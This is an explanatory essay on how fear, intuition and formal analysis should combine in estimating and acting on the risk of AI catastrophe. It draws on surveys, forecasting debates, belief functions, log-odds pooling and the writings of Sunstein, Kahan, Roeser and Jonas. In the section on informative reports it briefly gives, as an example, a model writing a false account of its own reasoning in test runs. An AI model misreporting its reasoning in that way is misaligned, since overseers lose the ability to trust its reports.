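Reassurance can also serve someone's interests. Kahn reports that the investor Gavin Baker asked Amodei to present AI more positively, partly because public hostility was making business harder for AI companies. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Anyone who discounts Clark's fear because Anthropic might profit from regulation should also discount the calm of people who might profit from avoiding it.

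### Stated probabilities and visible concern

Many researchers state high probabilities of catastrophe but show little sign of worry. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey, 48% of researchers who had recently published at two leading conferences gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. Only about 17% of those invited responded, and worried people may have been more likely to take part. Even so, hardly anyone in the field was behaving as if their work had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. In a criticism of the July letter reprinted by thezvi, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about it in this way.

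One explanation is that the survey numbers are not settled beliefs. A researcher who has never thought much about extinction may write "10%" just to fill in the form, and might write "1%" the following week. In that case, the researcher's calm is a better guide to what they expect than their answer is, and the survey is weaker evidence than it seems.

Another explanation is that people believe the number they give but do not act on it. They may treat 10% as "probably not", or wait for proof before changing anything. They may also be copying one another. If smoke drifts into a waiting room, each person may stay seated because the others look calm. Their calm is then not independent evidence that the room is safe.

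People who sincerely fear AI may keep working on it. According to Fortune (2026), Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. An engineer who believes someone more careless would replace her can put the risk at 20% and still stay in her job, so her staying is poor evidence that she doesn't believe her estimate.

It would help to ask researchers what probability they assign to the risk, why, and what they have changed because of it. A researcher who says 10% and has moved from building larger models to testing them for deception is probably sincere, but the move doesn't show that the estimate is right.

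### What makes a report informative

Ruth should give more weight to someone's fear if they have seen relevant evidence that she hasn't. This applies to someone who tests unreleased models and is frightened by how they behave, but not to that person's fears on every subject. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon did not think Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety, but feared that competition would eventually push even careful companies into accepting greater risks. An economist or a historian of arms races might judge the effects of competition at least as well as someone who works at an AI company.

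A report of fear is also more useful when it states what triggered the fear, because other people can check the trigger and tell whether two frightened people are reacting to the same thing. "I'm terrified" could have any cause, whereas "The model wrote a false account of its reasoning in a third of our tests" would be worth investigating even if the speaker felt calm. The unnamed sources in November gave triggers, but outsiders can't yet check those triggers or find out how many of the sources saw the same tests.

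People who sacrifice something to give a warning are less likely to be giving it for show. Coxon gave up a job. In a hostile opinion column, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) replies that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon, so he may have gained some attention. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI sacrificed much less by signing the July letter, since both companies had endorsed it.

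Companies can make sacrifices as well. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over possible critical cybersecurity risks. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic delayed an early stage of training its next model by six weeks. These delays are better evidence of real concern than a speech would be. But even a large sacrifice shows only that people are sincere. Some people have sold their houses because they sincerely expected a doomsday that never came.

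How the person reacted to earlier models also matters. Suppose one researcher found nine of the last ten models frightening, and would find the next one frightening with probability 0.9 whether or not it was dangerous. The ratio is 1, so their fear is not evidence. A colleague who was frightened by only one of the ten might react with probability 0.3 to a dangerous model and 0.1 to a safe one. The ratio is then 3, so the colleague's fear should raise Ruth's estimate from 10% to 25%.

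Few of the people who spoke out in 2026 have a clear record of this kind. Clark says he and Amodei were already "a little frightened" in their early years at OpenAI, so his alarm in 2025 was little change. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote beside his signature that the recent pace had shocked him even after three years of evaluating what AI systems can do. His shock is more informative because he had access and his reaction had changed, but it is direct evidence only about the speed of progress, and indirect evidence about catastrophe. Bengio, who had felt good about his research until ChatGPT appeared, is closer to the usually calm colleague.

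Ruth can use the same records to judge how much a colleague's calm should count. The colleague who is rarely frightened would stay calm with probability 0.7 if the next model were dangerous and 0.9 if it were safe. Hearing that this colleague feels fine should therefore lower Ruth's estimate of danger only from 10% to about 8%.

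## Combining feeling with analysis in an estimate and in a decision

Ruth starts from her own estimate of 10% whether she is adjusting for a friend's fear or a colleague's calm, and she didn't get that number by measuring anything. Sam also chose each factor in his three-step model by judgement, although the model looks more rigorous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Anyone who wants to combine a feeling with an analysis therefore needs to know how far to trust the analysis, and whether the feeling has already influenced it.

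### The dispute over subjective probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that such probabilities have no proper basis. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Human extinction caused by AI has no such class. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, which people have suggested, don't show whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine or would lose control of it.

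A good theory can sometimes replace a reference class. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

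In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, though a quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less and a quarter said 12% or more. The median for the skilled forecasters was 0.38%.

The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two median estimates of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment: 5% among AI researchers and about 50% among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, surveyed before it began. The two surveys worded the question slightly differently, but the gap may also reflect the audience's choice to spend an evening on AI risk.

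Agreement would not prove much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is probably better evidence about that text than about the danger.

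A forecaster can have an excellent record and still greatly exaggerate rare dangers, so we can't simply trust whoever has the best record, as we normally could. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a probability below 1%. If both predict a wide mix of events, showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

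This depends on mixing rare events with common ones. Suppose the second forecaster gives 1% to each of 1,000 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. If 1% were right, about ten of them should happen, but almost certainly none will. Testing forecasters on rare events alone can therefore reveal this fault. But people would still have to assume that someone good at predicting rare floods and bank failures is also good at predicting an AI catastrophe, which is the problem of the reference class again.

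People who work in forecasting reply that everyone makes claims about the future, and that numbers at least let others compare and check those claims. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and gives a 1% chance that AI will help someone shut down a national power grid by 2030. If such a shutdown happens, it alone can justify raising the estimate to at most one in 10,000. A sceptic who jumps to one in 100 has learned that the old estimate was wrong. Someone who had only called the risk "negligible" could change their mind just as much without anyone noticing.

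Forecasts about unusual events can also be useful. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to about 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators still said there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. Those forecasters found out within weeks whether they were right, but nobody will ever be able to collect a record of correct extinction forecasts.

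Forecasting records on nearer-term questions haven't so far settled whether to trust the skilled forecasters' estimates of extinction or the experts' higher ones. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups in the 2022 tournament were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had been resolved, on subjects from AI to hydrogen prices. A participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The experts did come closer on one AI question, giving an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while the skilled forecasters gave only 2.3%.

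Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these forecasts to restrict people's freedom, not to forecasting in general, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. They list reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, such as worried people being more likely to take up forecasting. They leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate it, on the grounds that anyone who wants restrictions has to justify them. That is a reasonable principle for governments, but Ruth can't use it to judge whether 10% is too high. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast without a reference class.

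### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn agrees that a single probability hides too much, and suggests tools that separate evidence from ignorance. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your *Belief* in a star, the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6, because you know that one of the six sides has a star. The *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6, because only the two blank sides are ruled out. The gap between them is your ignorance about the other three sides. If someone insists on a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

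An expert on AI risk could report the same three quantities, which must add up to 1: the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, and ignorance. An expert who says "25%" might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which is a claim to know everything relevant, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The evidence against catastrophe is three times as strong as the evidence for it in both cases, so Lohn's formula gives 25% for both. But in the second case, the expert knows almost nothing, and one discovery could change their estimate completely.

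The difference matters when someone combines two opinions. Suppose two experts with separate evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% are pure ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so the combined Plausibility is 100%. Catastrophe has no support only if both experts' evidence fails, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68, so the combined Belief is 32%.

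If the 85% and 80% are evidence against catastrophe, the result is very different. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, and there are two common ways to treat it. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief in catastrophe of 0.03/0.71, or about 4%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

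| What the experts mean by the rest | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 32% | 100% |
| "I have evidence against it" (Dempster's rule) | 4% | 4% |
| "I have evidence against it" (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |

The two experts' original numbers are the same in every row, so a government that asked only for a percentage could badly misunderstand them. But Lohn acknowledges that getting such different answers from different rules is an important shortcoming. People may also be no better at stating their Belief than at stating a probability, since both mean trying to quantify something nobody knows.

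The simplest part of Lohn's proposal is probably the most useful. He wants policymakers to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Ruth can ask herself the same questions about her fear. She may find that she has little evidence either way. Her dread would then be a response to how little anyone knows, which would give her good reason to want more research but little reason to expect a catastrophe.

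### Giving an intuition a weight

Suppose Sam revises his model until it gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050, but his gut feeling is still 20%. He could report 5% and leave the feeling out, which would protect the estimate from bad nights and alarming headlines and let other people check it. But he would lose anything his gut has picked up that the model lacks. The feeling may still affect the 5%, because feelings can influence which factors people choose, as they did for the forum writer who thought 37.5% was too high.

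Sam could instead use the feeling only as a reason to review the model, and stay at 5% unless the review finds a reason to change it. This suits dread of extinction, which has no record of accurate predictions. But if a large gap between the feeling and the model remains after an honest review, Sam may still suspect that the feeling reflects something the model misses.

The remaining option is to average the two estimates. It works best to average the logarithms of the odds, known as *log-odds*. Sam's model gives odds of 1 to 19 and his gut gives odds of 1 to 4, which are 4.75 times as high. If *w* is the weight on his gut, from 0 to 1, then

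combined odds = (1/19) × 4.75^*w*

With a weight of 0.25, the odds are 4.75^0.25 (about 1.48) to 19, a probability of about 7.2%. The table compares this method with an ordinary average.

| Weight on Sam's gut | Average in log-odds | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 6.5% |
| 0.25 | 7.2% | 8.75% |
| 0.5 | 10.3% | 12.5% |

Averaging log-odds handles new evidence consistently. Suppose Sam weights the two estimates equally and then gets evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. With log-odds, he gets the same answer whether he updates before or after averaging. An ordinary average of the probabilities gives him 21.4% if he updates first and 22.2% if he averages first.

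Lohn recommends a version of this method, called *logarithmic pooling*, for experts who have read the same articles and reached different conclusions. Sam's gut feeling and his model are also based on the same articles. Averaging treats the feeling as a second estimate from the same evidence, so the result always lies between 5% and 20%. Multiplying his odds by a likelihood ratio for the feeling could count those articles twice.

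A feeling of calm works the same way. If Sam's gut estimate had been 1%, giving it a weight of 0.25 would have lowered his estimate from 5% to about 3.4%.

The formula doesn't specify what weight Sam should use. The engineer who reviews code could test several weights for her unease on her 500 recorded changes and keep the one that best predicted the faults, but Sam has no list of past catastrophes to test weights on. The 20% is also partly invented. If he had called the same feeling 40%, a weight of 0.25 would have given him 9% instead of 7.2%.

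### Whether the weight changes the decision

Since no record can determine the weight, Sam should ask whether any reasonable weight would change what he does. The answer depends on how likely a catastrophe must be for a precaution to be worth its cost. If a precaution costs one unit and would prevent a loss of 100 units, it is worth taking when the probability is above 1%. If it costs eight units, the threshold is 8%.

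Suppose Sam has to advise his government on two proposals. One requires AI companies to show regularly that they can shut down their models, and he works out a threshold of 1% for it. The other is a long pause in training more powerful models, for which he works out a threshold of 8%.

He should support the shutdown tests whatever weight he gives his gut, because his model's estimate and his gut estimate are both far above 1%. The pause is a harder decision, because his combined estimate passes 8% only when the weight on his gut reaches about 0.32. If he thinks only weights from 0.1 to 0.25 are reasonable, he should oppose the pause. If he thinks 0.5 is also reasonable, the decision depends on which weight he picks, and he would do better to look for a less burdensome version of the pause, or for evidence that would bring the two estimates closer together.

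The threshold may be less certain than the weight. If the pause would prevent only half of the catastrophes, its threshold doubles to 16%, and no weight up to 0.5 would justify it. If the pause costs half as much as he thought, the threshold falls to 4%, and even his model's estimate would justify it.

Sam also has to use the probability of catastrophe *without* the precaution. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that an asteroid is less likely to kill everyone because people would probably try to deflect it, but that this is no reason to stop preparing to do so. Similarly, if Sam reached 5% by assuming that companies will test whether they can shut down their models, he can't use it to show that the tests are unnecessary.

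When nobody can estimate the probability precisely, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly recommends asking which assumptions matter, what evidence would change the assessment, and which measures work under a range of plausible conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that suit a range of estimates, but add that these should do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. That requirement is too strict as a general rule. People whose houses never burn down lose money on fire insurance, but most of them are still right to buy it.

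Some decisions don't require a probability. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, considers cases where people can describe the possible outcomes but have no basis for saying how likely each one is. He suggests that the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years may be an example. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should adopt it without working out where in that range they fall.

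Harder cases may call for the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example Sunstein takes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, you should take the second. Gardiner, following John Rawls, thinks the rule makes sense when there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they give up by avoiding it.

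An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits maximin. But people do care about what they would give up. Avoiding the worst outcomes of AI altogether could mean giving up enormous gains in health and wealth, which are worth much more than Gardiner's extra $50. Sunstein therefore wants officials to compare how bad the worst outcome is with how much they would lose by avoiding it. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise, and he names AI among his examples. He does not treat anyone's fear as evidence for this conclusion, and says he is sceptical about relying on intuition in such cases.

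### Emotions and the fairness of a risk

A decision about a risk depends on more than its probability and the number of people it could kill. Suppose a mountaineer has a one in 1,000 chance of dying on a climb she chose for pleasure. A family living below a badly built dam has the same chance of dying this year, but nobody asked them and the electricity goes to another city. Many people would feel indignant about the dam and not about the climb. They would be indignant because someone else imposed the risk on the family and took the benefit, so their indignation is no sign that the dam is more dangerous.

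In *Moral Emotions and the Promises and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that emotions help people assess justice, fairness, dignity, responsibility and autonomy. She thinks these emotional assessments are often right, though she accepts that emotions can cloud people's understanding of quantitative information. In a reply to a critic, she describes emotions as a source of practical rationality and rejects the common view that they are the opposite of reason.

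On this view, officials should ask people what exactly troubles them about AI. Someone who is frightened and angry that a few companies are taking a risk on everyone's behalf has a moral objection that would still be good if the risk were 1% instead of 10%. But their anger would be no reason to raise their estimate of the risk from 1% to 10%.

Roeser (2019) explains in a set of slides how this could work in practice. Discussions would start from people's emotions but leave room for technical expertise, and experts and laypeople would develop scenarios for morally acceptable technologies together. This could bring out objections that a calculation of expected deaths would miss, but it doesn't settle whose moral feelings are right when they conflict. A patient whose illness AI might cure could be just as indignant about a pause as the angry person is about the race to build AI, and the participants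 would have to weigh both complaints.

### Whether the law should respond to public fear

Sunstein has long warned governments not to follow public fear. In *Misfearing* (2006), he argues that people are sometimes afraid when they face no significant danger and sometimes ignore serious risks, and that probability neglect is one of the causes. He recommends cost-benefit analysis by experts whom politicians can't easily pressure. Listing the costs and benefits makes it harder for a vivid story to dominate a decision, and it can also reveal a danger that too few people fear.

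Sunstein has suggested that when a risk is small, governments may do best to change the subject, since even reassuring discussions can increase alarm. This makes sense if officials know the risk is small. But expert estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of hundreds, so an official who changed the subject would be guessing that the lowest estimates are correct. Because of this disagreement, cost-benefit analysis can't correct the public's fear of AI as it can correct a fear of flying. It can still expose the assumptions behind a policy, as Sam's thresholds did.

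The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), objects that Sunstein treats fear as a failed calculation. Kahan thinks people use emotion to work out which attitude to a risk fits their values. Egalitarians tend to worry about pollution and nuclear power, which they associate with commerce and inequality. Individualists tend to dismiss those dangers and worry that gun control will leave them defenceless. In one survey he cites, the number of deaths was not the main issue for most opponents of more gun control, 87% of whom said it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection even if gun control greatly reduced crime.

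Kahan, Slovic and others studied how feelings affect people's views of nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. About 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about it, but almost 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Feelings had a larger influence on the views of participants who already knew something about nanotechnology, and of those who received information before giving their opinion. If feeling were only a substitute for information, it should have mattered less to these better-informed participants.

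Kahan says this result isn't conclusive, because people who know something about a technology have had more chance to form a definite feeling about it, and that feeling would predict their opinions better whether it expressed their values or merely biased them. In his reply, Sunstein argues that culture influences people because their ability to reason is limited, so its influence can't be an alternative explanation.

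The two sides also disagree about democracy. Kahan and Slovic (2006) argue in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular perceptions of risk as errors. Kahan adds that experts may know more than the public about the size of a risk but have no special insight into which values the law should express. He doesn't think every fear deserves respect, though, because people can criticise the values behind an emotion and educate their emotions. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) concede in *Fear of Democracy* that expert analysis may have one real advantage, because it can keep the law out of divisive fights over whose culture it endorses.

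If Kahan is right, public fear of AI deserves more political attention but is weaker evidence of danger. An egalitarian who distrusts powerful companies might fear AI whether or not it is likely to cause a catastrophe, and an individualist who dislikes regulation might stay calm in either case. A government could then learn something from their feelings about the society each wants to live in, but hardly anything about whether people will be able to control a powerful system.

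Kahan also thinks that people reject sound information when accepting it would threaten their group's identity. Individualists became more open to evidence about clean air when the remedies included a market in pollution permits, which they could support. A person who hates regulation may accept evidence about AI risk more readily if the proposed remedies include making companies pay for the damage they cause.

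### Caution in inquiry and caution in action

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave fear a larger role than any of these writers did. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he proposed a *heuristics of fear*, which means using fear to discover what matters. People often recognise how much they value something only when they see they could lose it. Someone who has never thought about whether humanity should continue may imagine its end and find that they care about its survival more than almost anything else.

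Jonas also thought that modern technology calls for unusual caution. According to TheCollector, he contrasted evolution, which is safer because it proceeds in many tiny steps, with technology, which compresses those steps into a few huge ones. He concluded that no hope of a better life can justify risking everything, so bad forecasts should carry more weight than good ones when humanity's survival is in question.

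For Jonas, a public that isn't afraid of AI should try to imagine what it could lose. This is a good way for people to discover what they value, but it can't show how likely they are to lose it. Some writers apply his idea to AI and conclude that development should slow down until there is enough evidence to rule out the worst forecasts. Taken literally, this standard could stop AI development for ever, because no amount of evidence can reduce the probability of those forecasts to zero. Jonas's rule needs a threshold like Sam's before anyone can use it to choose between policies.

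His advice is easier to accept as a rule for acting than as a rule for believing. Bengio, crediting the researcher Allan Dafoe, observes that caution means very different things in scientific inquiry and in decision-making. He illustrates this with a 1939 discussion between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. By Szilard's account, Fermi put the possibility at 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that it would happen and take every necessary precaution.

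They could both have accepted 10% and still disagreed about what to do. A careful scientist wouldn't announce a discovery that had a 10% chance of being real, but a 10% chance that an enemy will get an atomic bomb is enough for a careful government to take seriously. Szilard looks wise because the chain reaction turned out to be possible, which is also why people remember the story. There must be many forgotten cases in which someone prepared for a 10% possibility that came to nothing. Szilard's precautions were sensible because of the 10% and the size of the danger, and would have been just as sensible if the reaction had proved impossible.

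Sam can be cautious in both ways. In his report to the government, he should write 5%, explain how he got it, and mention that his gut feeling is 20%. He can then recommend the shutdown tests, because 5% is well above their threshold. He shouldn't raise the 5% to 10% to be cautious. If he did, and officials then lowered their threshold for the pause from 8% to 4% for the same reason, they would have counted caution twice, and readers of the report couldn't tell.
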